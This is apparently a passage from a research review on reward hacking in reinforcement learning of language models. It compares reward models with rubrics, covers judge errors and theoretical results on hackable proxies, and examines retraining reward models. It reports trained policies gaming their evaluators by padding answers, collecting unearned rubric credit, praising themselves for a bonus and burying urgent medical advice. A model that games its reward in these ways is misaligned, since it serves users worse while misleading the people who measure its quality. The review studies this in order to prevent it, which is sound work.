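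Baldo and colleagues used a different judge and shorter conversations, so the original validation applies only loosely to their scores. Two more AI judges rated the same conversations, and their scores also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the decline. It could still be due to chance, because the best of many checkpoints usually looks better than it is, and all three judges rated the same conversations. The similar decline in the run with longer exchanges makes chance less plausible.

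The breakdown of the MindEval score shows what kind of quality was lost:

| Aspect | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |

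About half of the overall decline comes from the last aspect, which covers natural wording and the absence of repetitive or formulaic phrases. The policy's counselling became much more mechanical but only slightly less competent. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also requires that the policy end up worse than before training, and a fall from the peak doesn't show that.

EQ-Bench may understate the damage to the stories. Its judge scores each story separately, so a story doesn't lose marks when nearly all the others are also "galactic". MindEval's judge reads a whole conversation and can at least detect repetition within it.

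A learned evaluator remained reliable in one case where researchers could check correctness against an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, using an AI judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. The judge never saw the answer key. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. A short run on questions with definite answers offers less room for exploitation than counselling or fiction, but it shows that a learned evaluator can stay valid while the policy changes. The more immediate limit was saturation, since all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups.

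## Do written rubrics resist exploitation better than reward models?

Rubrics avoid some of the errors that policies exploit in reward models, but the judge may give a response credit it hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out something important. A better judge reduces the first problem but cannot supply a missing criterion.

### The case for written criteria

*Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that people can read and edit the principles in a rubric but cannot directly read a reward model's standards. If a policy starts padding its answers, a developer can look for the criterion that rewards padding and rewrite it. With a reward model, the developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain. Baldo and colleagues did this, and quality still declined.

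A rubric also splits one broad judgement into narrower checks, which a response is less likely to pass on style alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this makes the reward harder to game because the reward depends only on features that matter for quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares scores for two good responses to a request for a sentence containing the word "dense". Skywork, a leading reward model, scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while a judge with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's scores would favour one wording for no good reason.

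The same paper trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, using either checklists or one of two reward models to pick the better response. Only checklists improved scores on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with checklists and fell to 69.5% with Skywork, one of the reward models. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%.

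That experiment provides little evidence about exploitation, because the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs and had no chance to build on an evaluator's mistakes over many rounds. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The remedy was to add one requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly and without excess material, which shows the practical advantage of written criteria.

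### How much do rubrics improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. They scored responses by adding up the weights of the criteria met, and also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains. A separate experiment on HealthBench shows where they come from:

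| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounted for much of the improvement, and turning it into a rubric added about four points. Rubrics also helped weaker judges. When the judge had 7 billion parameters, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without.

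Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI judge's ratings, not with a trained reward model, so these results don't show that rubrics outperform reward models. In their main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was also both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could have scored well in training and on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond is less open to this problem because its questions have definite answers, and the gain there was smaller.

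### When the judge gives unearned credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this judge against much stronger ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, then graded the responses with the same rubrics. Since the prompts, responses, criteria and weights were the same, any difference between the training judge's scores and the panel's had to come from the judges.

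Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel's majority | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
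| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credits were ones that no panel judge would have given. That share may have risen partly because genuine improvements ran out, leaving errors as a larger part of the new credits. But the policy also got slightly worse after step 200. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at that step and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits under the weak judge, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

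The errors fell into three groups of similar size. A judge might accept a response that met only part of a criterion, read a claim into a response that never stated it, or accept a related claim in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but in nearly the same proportions.

The remaining rejections under the strong judge may not all be errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts and found that the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some rejected credits could therefore be disagreements between similarly reliable graders.

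Since a panel is expensive to run, they also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample responses, and measure how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost until the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop. But the gap measures progress towards meeting the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric omits.

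Judges can also have preferences that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added such preferences to a rubric score by giving a bonus of 0.5 to responses with a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when the feature had often appeared in good responses early in training. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

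### A perfect score for a poor answer

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad response. One question in the training data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The table shows a paraphrase of the question's rubric, the weights they used in training, and the scores of two invented responses.

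| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps that give a full dose of 780 mEq | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
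| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.68** |

Response A then says that the patient needs no more blood tests until the next day, and never mentions looking for the cause of the acidosis. Response B leaves out the arithmetic but says that doctors must find and treat the cause, which could be diabetes or poisoning, and keep checking the patient's potassium, because bicarbonate can lower it dangerously.

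Response B is much safer, but the rubric has no criteria for causes or monitoring. If these were the only two responses in a group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1. A better judge would not help, since both scores are correct under the rubric. Adding two criteria would fix this case, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

### What rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the policy they had trained on medical questions with the strong judge. They compared its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the responses without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

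| Aspect | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for including something to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of those for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

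Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every way it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes, but removing these criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

A stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

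The evidence has some weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once. Their "rubric-free" judges also had instructions that amount to a general rubric. These listed five aspects of quality and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual correctness scale counted false claims, so longer responses would tend to lose marks even if the share of false claims stayed the same. As the policy met more of the content criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share hardly changed.

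The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about avoiding faults carry 22.5% of the weight. Excluding ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of the original prompts. This fits the explanation, although the prompts differed as well as the rubrics.

### Missing criteria or a bad formula?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and three training runs. The average score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the average on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which cover whether the response suits the user's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against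 burying the advice to seek emergency care in a wordy answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to adding up the criteria, which lets a response offset a serious omission with easy points elsewhere. The paper tests this incentive before training by measuring how edits to the untrained model's answers change the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

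The paper then changed how the criteria earned credit. In one version, related criteria formed a group that counted only if the response met all of them. Another version, called ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a description of what a good answer achieves and what would make it fail. Both versions were also less harmful than the simple sum, as was adding a single criterion about answering the question and staying within its scope:

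| Training reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Simple sum | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |
| Simple sum plus the scope criterion | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the scope criterion | 43.1 |

Both explanations seem partly right, since changing the formula and adding a criterion each helped, and doing both helped most. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so its benefit on this measure is unsurprising. Even the best version in the table scored well below the untrained model.

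The harm also varied by subject. On a common set of criteria, average scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, two judges without a rubric disagreed about whether training had made the answers worse. Among comparisons with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.2%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently.

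### How the two kinds of evaluator compare

None of these experiments trained the same policy against a rubric and a reward model long enough to see which failed first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out random criteria at each step, tracks the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, much as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

The clearer difference is that a developer can find and correct mistakes in a rubric by reading its criteria and testing them on edited answers before training. A reward model's criteria are hidden in its weights, so the "galactic" habit became visible only in the policy's stories. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. But a missing criterion is harder to spot than a bad one, and the judge still has hidden preferences in its weights.

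Zhang and colleagues show in a simplified model that reward errors do the most harm when they misrank the best responses, because training shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. A reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly can still guide training almost as well as a perfect one, but a reward that misranks the top responses eventually makes the policy worse. Rubrics are vulnerable to this error because an excellent response and a good one can both meet every criterion.

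To separate such responses, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare strong answers from other models and add criteria for the differences it found. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 34.4% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 added all of these criteria before training, so they covered only differences among the other models' answers.

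## Is there a proof that fixed criteria must fail?

The experiments described so far show particular fixed evaluators failing on particular tasks. A proof could show that every fixed evaluator fails, however carefully its developers choose the criteria. Chen and colleagues call fixed rubrics "mathematically guaranteed to fail across tasks", but the theorem they rely on, from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), establishes much less. Three other theoretical results bear on the question, and their conclusions depend on what the policy can do and how much the evaluator's designer knows.

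### A reward that a rubric cannot predict

*CARMO* considers a rubric with a finite number of criteria, each of which gives every response a numerical score. An evaluator predicts the true reward with a weighted sum of these scores plus a constant. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any such rubric, there is some true reward that no choice of weights can predict better than guessing the average every time.

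An example with one criterion and three equally likely responses shows how this can happen:

| Response | Criterion c | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | −2 |
| Z | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the evaluator predicts R as a × c + b. Its errors on the three responses are 1 − a − b, −2 − b and 1 + a − b. Squaring and averaging them gives

2 + b² + (2/3)a²

which is smallest when a and b are both zero. The best the evaluator can do is ignore the criterion and predict 0, the average reward, for every response. Its mean squared error is then 2, which is exactly the variance of R.

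The criterion is useless here because its covariance with the reward is zero: (1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) + (−1) × 1)/3 = 0. The general proof gives such a reward for any rubric. Each criterion is a vector with one entry per response, so n criteria and the constant vector span at most n + 1 dimensions. If there are more than n + 1 responses, some direction is perpendicular to all of these vectors, and a reward in that direction has zero covariance with every criterion.

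The proof therefore applies only when there are more possible responses than criteria. Language models meet this condition because they can write an enormous number of responses. But within a single group of eight responses, seven suitable criteria and a constant can reproduce any set of scores.

The theorem also covers only weighted sums. In the example, R = 3c² − 2, so an evaluator that squares the criterion predicts the reward perfectly. Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, which produces a single overall rating, is not limited to weighted sums either. But using other formulas adds little when the criteria give only yes-or-no verdicts. Ten such criteria allow 1,024 patterns of verdicts, and any formula gives the same score to all responses with the same pattern. If the true reward varies only within patterns and has the same average in each, no formula based on the verdicts can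 predict it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's proof starts with a rubric and constructs a reward to defeat it. Developers instead start with a quality they care about and write criteria to measure it. For any reward, a perfect rubric exists in principle, because one criterion could equal the reward. The theorem does not establish whether anyone can write that criterion down in practice.

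Chen and colleagues also conclude that, as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero, but the theorem assigns no probabilities to rewards. A similar conclusion would follow if the true reward were random, with an independent normal value for each of N equally likely responses. A rubric with n independent criteria would then explain, on average, n/(N − 1) of the reward's variance, or 0.2% for 20 criteria and 10,001 responses. But people don't write rubrics for rewards like this, which would be as likely to favour nonsense as a good answer.

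The theorem also does not involve a learning policy. The probabilities of the prompts and responses never change, so the theorem cannot show that a rubric that works at the start of training will stop working later.

The result also applies to adaptive rubrics, which have a finite number of criteria at any moment. Even a method that wrote 20 new criteria at each of 200 training steps would have only 4,000, and there would still be some reward that they could not predict. CARMO's own score is a single number for each prompt and response, so there is also a reward that it cannot predict. Gupta and colleagues offer only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria can avoid the problem, and their argument assumes that the system finds criteria that correlate with the new reward.

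In the CARMO paper, a fixed rubric is one that uses the same criteria for every prompt. CARMO instead has a language model write criteria for each prompt, much as Gunjal and colleagues did for their fixed rubrics. The more reliable version of CARMO writes the criteria from the prompt and then applies them unchanged to all the responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, CARMO agreed with human preferences 93.3% of the time on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 91.4% for the prompts of Prometheus, an earlier rubric-based evaluator, and 88.5% for a standard AI judge. These results support fitting the criteria to the prompt, but they don't test whether criteria should change as the policy learns.

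Gupta and colleagues are more careful than the survey. They present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as "a theoretical refutation of their performance in complex real-world settings". Chen and colleagues cite the theorem as confirmation that reward models must fail and that rubrics are better, although it is about the limits of rubrics.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

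In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "hackable" if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. If the proxy is unhackable, any change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward leaves the expected true reward at least as high.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward works like a rubric with three criteria. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 point:

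- **The proxy omits the kitchen.** This proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher must clean at least one more of the other two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.
- **The proxy counts only the attic.** This proxy is hackable. It prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, although the second plan is worth twice as much.

Whether slightly wrong weights cause harm also depends on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room. If the kitchen is instead worth 3 points, the same proxy wrongly scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

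These conclusions assume that the robot always follows one definite plan, but a language model assigns probabilities to many responses. If the robot can likewise choose among plans at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

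Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can give a worse policy a higher expected score. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle response has an expected quality and an expected score of 1. A policy that writes the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has a lower expected quality, 0.8, but a higher expected score, 1.2.

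Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the policy can be any assignment of probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For a single prompt, this follows from geometry. Expected reward is a probability-weighted sum, so policies with equal expected true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal expected proxy reward. Unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel, some change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. They are parallel only if the proxy equals the true reward times a constant, plus another constant, and the multiplier must be positive for the two rewards to order policies the same way.

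The theorem still holds if one considers only policies that come close to the best possible reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It applies to any set of policies with "volume", meaning that the set contains some policy and all slightly different ones. Policies within a small KL divergence of the starting policy form such a set, so limiting how far the policy moves does not make a proxy unhackable, though it may limit the damage.

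For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues find that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To construct one, they gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before any pair reverses, its two policies must tie, and the reward at that point is a proxy that ranks them equally without reversing the order of any other pair.

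*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a minor gap in this theorem. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and the proof works only if the points do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so two policies are not enough. If one policy earns more true reward than the other, any proxy that scores them differently ranks them either in the same order or in reverse.

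A guarantee about two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable when comparing only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the corrected proxy. If the second policy scores higher than the first under this proxy, it is no worse under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover the policies that training passes through before reaching the second policy.

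### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from the better one to the worse one. In the example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, a policy that fully maximises the proxy always writes the best response. The definition also includes harmless disagreements, in which the proxy gives a low score to some excellent behaviour that training was very unlikely to discover.

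It is also unclear whether the theorem about all policies covers real language models. The number of possible responses far exceeds the number of weights in any network, so the probability assignments a network can produce have no volume in the space of all possible assignments. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume for which the theorem's conclusion holds, and others for which it fails.

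Where the theorem holds, it applies to adaptive evaluators too. Each retrained reward model is a new proxy, and it is hackable unless it orders all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the resulting policy before using it, rather than changing the proxy during training.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a policy against a compressed evaluator, meaning one that reduces many aspects of quality to a simple score. They base this on their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which is not a theorem. Compression gives different behaviours the same score, and they argue that the policy then drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. But the robot's proxy without the kitchen is compressed in this way, and if the robot follows definite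 plans, a higher-scoring plan is never truly worse. Compression makes hacking possible, but whether it happens depends on which behaviours are available and which of them training finds.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closest to proving that a fixed evaluator must eventually do harm, because it models optimisation over time. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another.

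One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no value can fall below zero. If the two values in each pair stay equal as the system optimises the proxy, the results are:

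| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Here it falls because each further gain in revenue and engagement takes away more diversity and well-being. At the start, one more unit of revenue and engagement reduces diversity and well-being by only about 0.14 units. By the fourth row, it reduces them by about 2.3. Unfamiliar responses are not the cause, since this proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly throughout.

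Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large under two conditions:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable relative to its cost as it increases, along with some technical assumptions.
2. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

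If gaining one unit of revenue always meant losing exactly one unit of diversity, the first condition would fail, and the trade would leave true utility unchanged.

The model may help explain why the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained became more complete but much less concise, since every addition makes an answer longer. But the theorem assumes that optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, while a training run can stop earlier. It also does not predict when the decline begins.

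### Does updating the proxy help?

In the same model, a fixed, incomplete proxy can be safe. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those levels, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But it is hard to make a system preserve many attributes that nobody has told it about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person change the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals, but this does not guarantee any benefit. In the worst case, the robot could greatly reduce an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the person could react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

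Updating helps if the robot is also efficient, meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for a measured one. The person should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers have chosen the right proxy. When all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the system should stop optimizing. If it has already gone past that point, the designers should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

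The proof guarantees improvement only over small changes, so the person must update the proxy before the robot makes large ones. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and the person always includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

This is the clearest theoretical support for adaptive evaluators, but it depends on a person who knows the value of every attribute, including those the proxy omits. In the recommendation example, that person could reach the best outcome by switching the system off at the third row, without ever changing the proxy. A language model that rewrites a rubric based on the policy's responses lacks this information. It may detect that the responses have become long, but it must still estimate whether the extra length does more good than harm.

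### Does seeing the whole group help?

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* gives a theoretical argument for evaluators that score each response using the whole group of responses. An ordinary evaluator uses only the prompt and the response it is scoring. A group-based evaluator can match any ordinary evaluator's scores without using the other responses, so the best group-based evaluator ranks responses at least as well as the best ordinary one.

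This argument would work for any extra information. An evaluator that also knows the day of the week can ignore it, so the best such evaluator does no worse either. Showing that seeing the group is useful would require a case where it leads to better rankings.

In many cases, seeing the whole group of responses would not improve an evaluator's rankings. If each response has a true quality that doesn't depend on the others, an evaluator that scores each one separately already ranks every pair correctly when its scores equal that quality. The group matters when a response's value depends on the others, as with the counselling replies that opened with "Okay".

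The comparison also assumes the best possible evaluators, which nobody has. A trained evaluator learns from limited data, and extra input gives it more ways to go wrong. For example, it could learn to pick out differences between responses that are unrelated to quality. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained group-based evaluator outperforms an ordinary one.

The argument also does not show that an evaluator needs retraining, because it compares the two kinds of evaluator on responses from a single policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* bases the case for retraining on a further premise, that an evaluator trained on earlier responses may separate the current policy's responses less well. The paper also derives a lower bound on the average score gap between better and worse responses. This bound rises with the two rewards used to train the rubric writer,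 one for separating the responses in a group and one for agreeing with known rankings. But the bound includes a remainder that can change between training rounds, so higher rewards in a later round do not guarantee a larger gap.

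## What happens when the reward model is retrained as the policy changes?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating a proxy helps only if the person updating it knows what it leaves out. The oldest way to find out is to collect new human preferences on the current policy's responses. Developers then retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. The new reward model is harder to exploit, but training with it often fails to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

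### The loop

1. The current policy writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts.
2. People, or a stronger model standing in for them, choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model on these choices.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for a while, and the loop starts again.

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes is an idea that predates chatbots. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Christiano and colleagues (2017) for reward models that keep learning from comparisons between pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's behaviour). For language models, the Llama 2 report (2023) is an early source on the problem of outdated reward models. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) cites that report for the finding that a gap opens between the policy's responses and the annotated ones after only a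 few updates. The usual remedy is more annotation, which is slow and expensive.

To see how new comparisons correct an error, consider how a standard reward model turns scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the old reward model adds 2 points for a quirk that people don't care about. It predicts that people will choose a response with the quirk over an otherwise equal one 88% of the time. In the new comparisons they choose it only 50% of the time, so retraining shrinks the bonus towards zero.

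This only works if the new data contain pairs in which one response has the quirk and the other doesn't. In the earlier example of a quirk that compounds over many updates, about 490 of 1,000 random pairs would show this contrast after 100 updates, but only about 11 would after 200, when nearly every response has the quirk. So developers who wait too long will learn little about the habit they most need to correct. One solution is to pair behaviour from different policies. Zong and colleagues (2026) report that a method called DAPPER does this.

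Retraining also makes scores harder to compare over the course of training. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out, a fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary objective, so the same response earns the same score throughout training. Once the reward model changes, the average score may rise because the policy has improved or because the new reward model gives higher scores. Old scores also become outdated, so PEBBLE (2021), another method in the survey by Zong and colleagues, rescores its stored trajectories whenever the reward model changes.

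### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this loop four times under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the other reward models had 70 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions.

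In each round, the policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same base model each time. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, from which GRPO derives. Every 300 steps, they measured the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

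They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons that train the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward that the policy maximises | The latest reward model's score; the mean of all the reward models' scores; the lowest of their scores; the score of one model with their averaged weights |
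| Policy at the start of each round | The original model; the previous round's final policy; a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights |

Overoptimisation fell over successive rounds of retraining. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences with all three ways of combining comparisons, provided the policy restarted from the original model. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

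Training the reward model on all the comparisons together worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The amount of data explains part of this, because by the fourth round that reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. But using only the latest 1,000 also gave a large improvement over the first round, so fresh comparisons help even without more data, although this configuration had only four seeds. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model that had 4,000 comparisons from the start, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a developer could get by collecting more data before training.

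Combining several reward models was no better than using the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. When each had 160 million, taking the mean or lowest of their scores gave results close to those from combining all the comparisons.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust option. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When comparisons were sampled the same way, policies that restarted from the original model improved every time.

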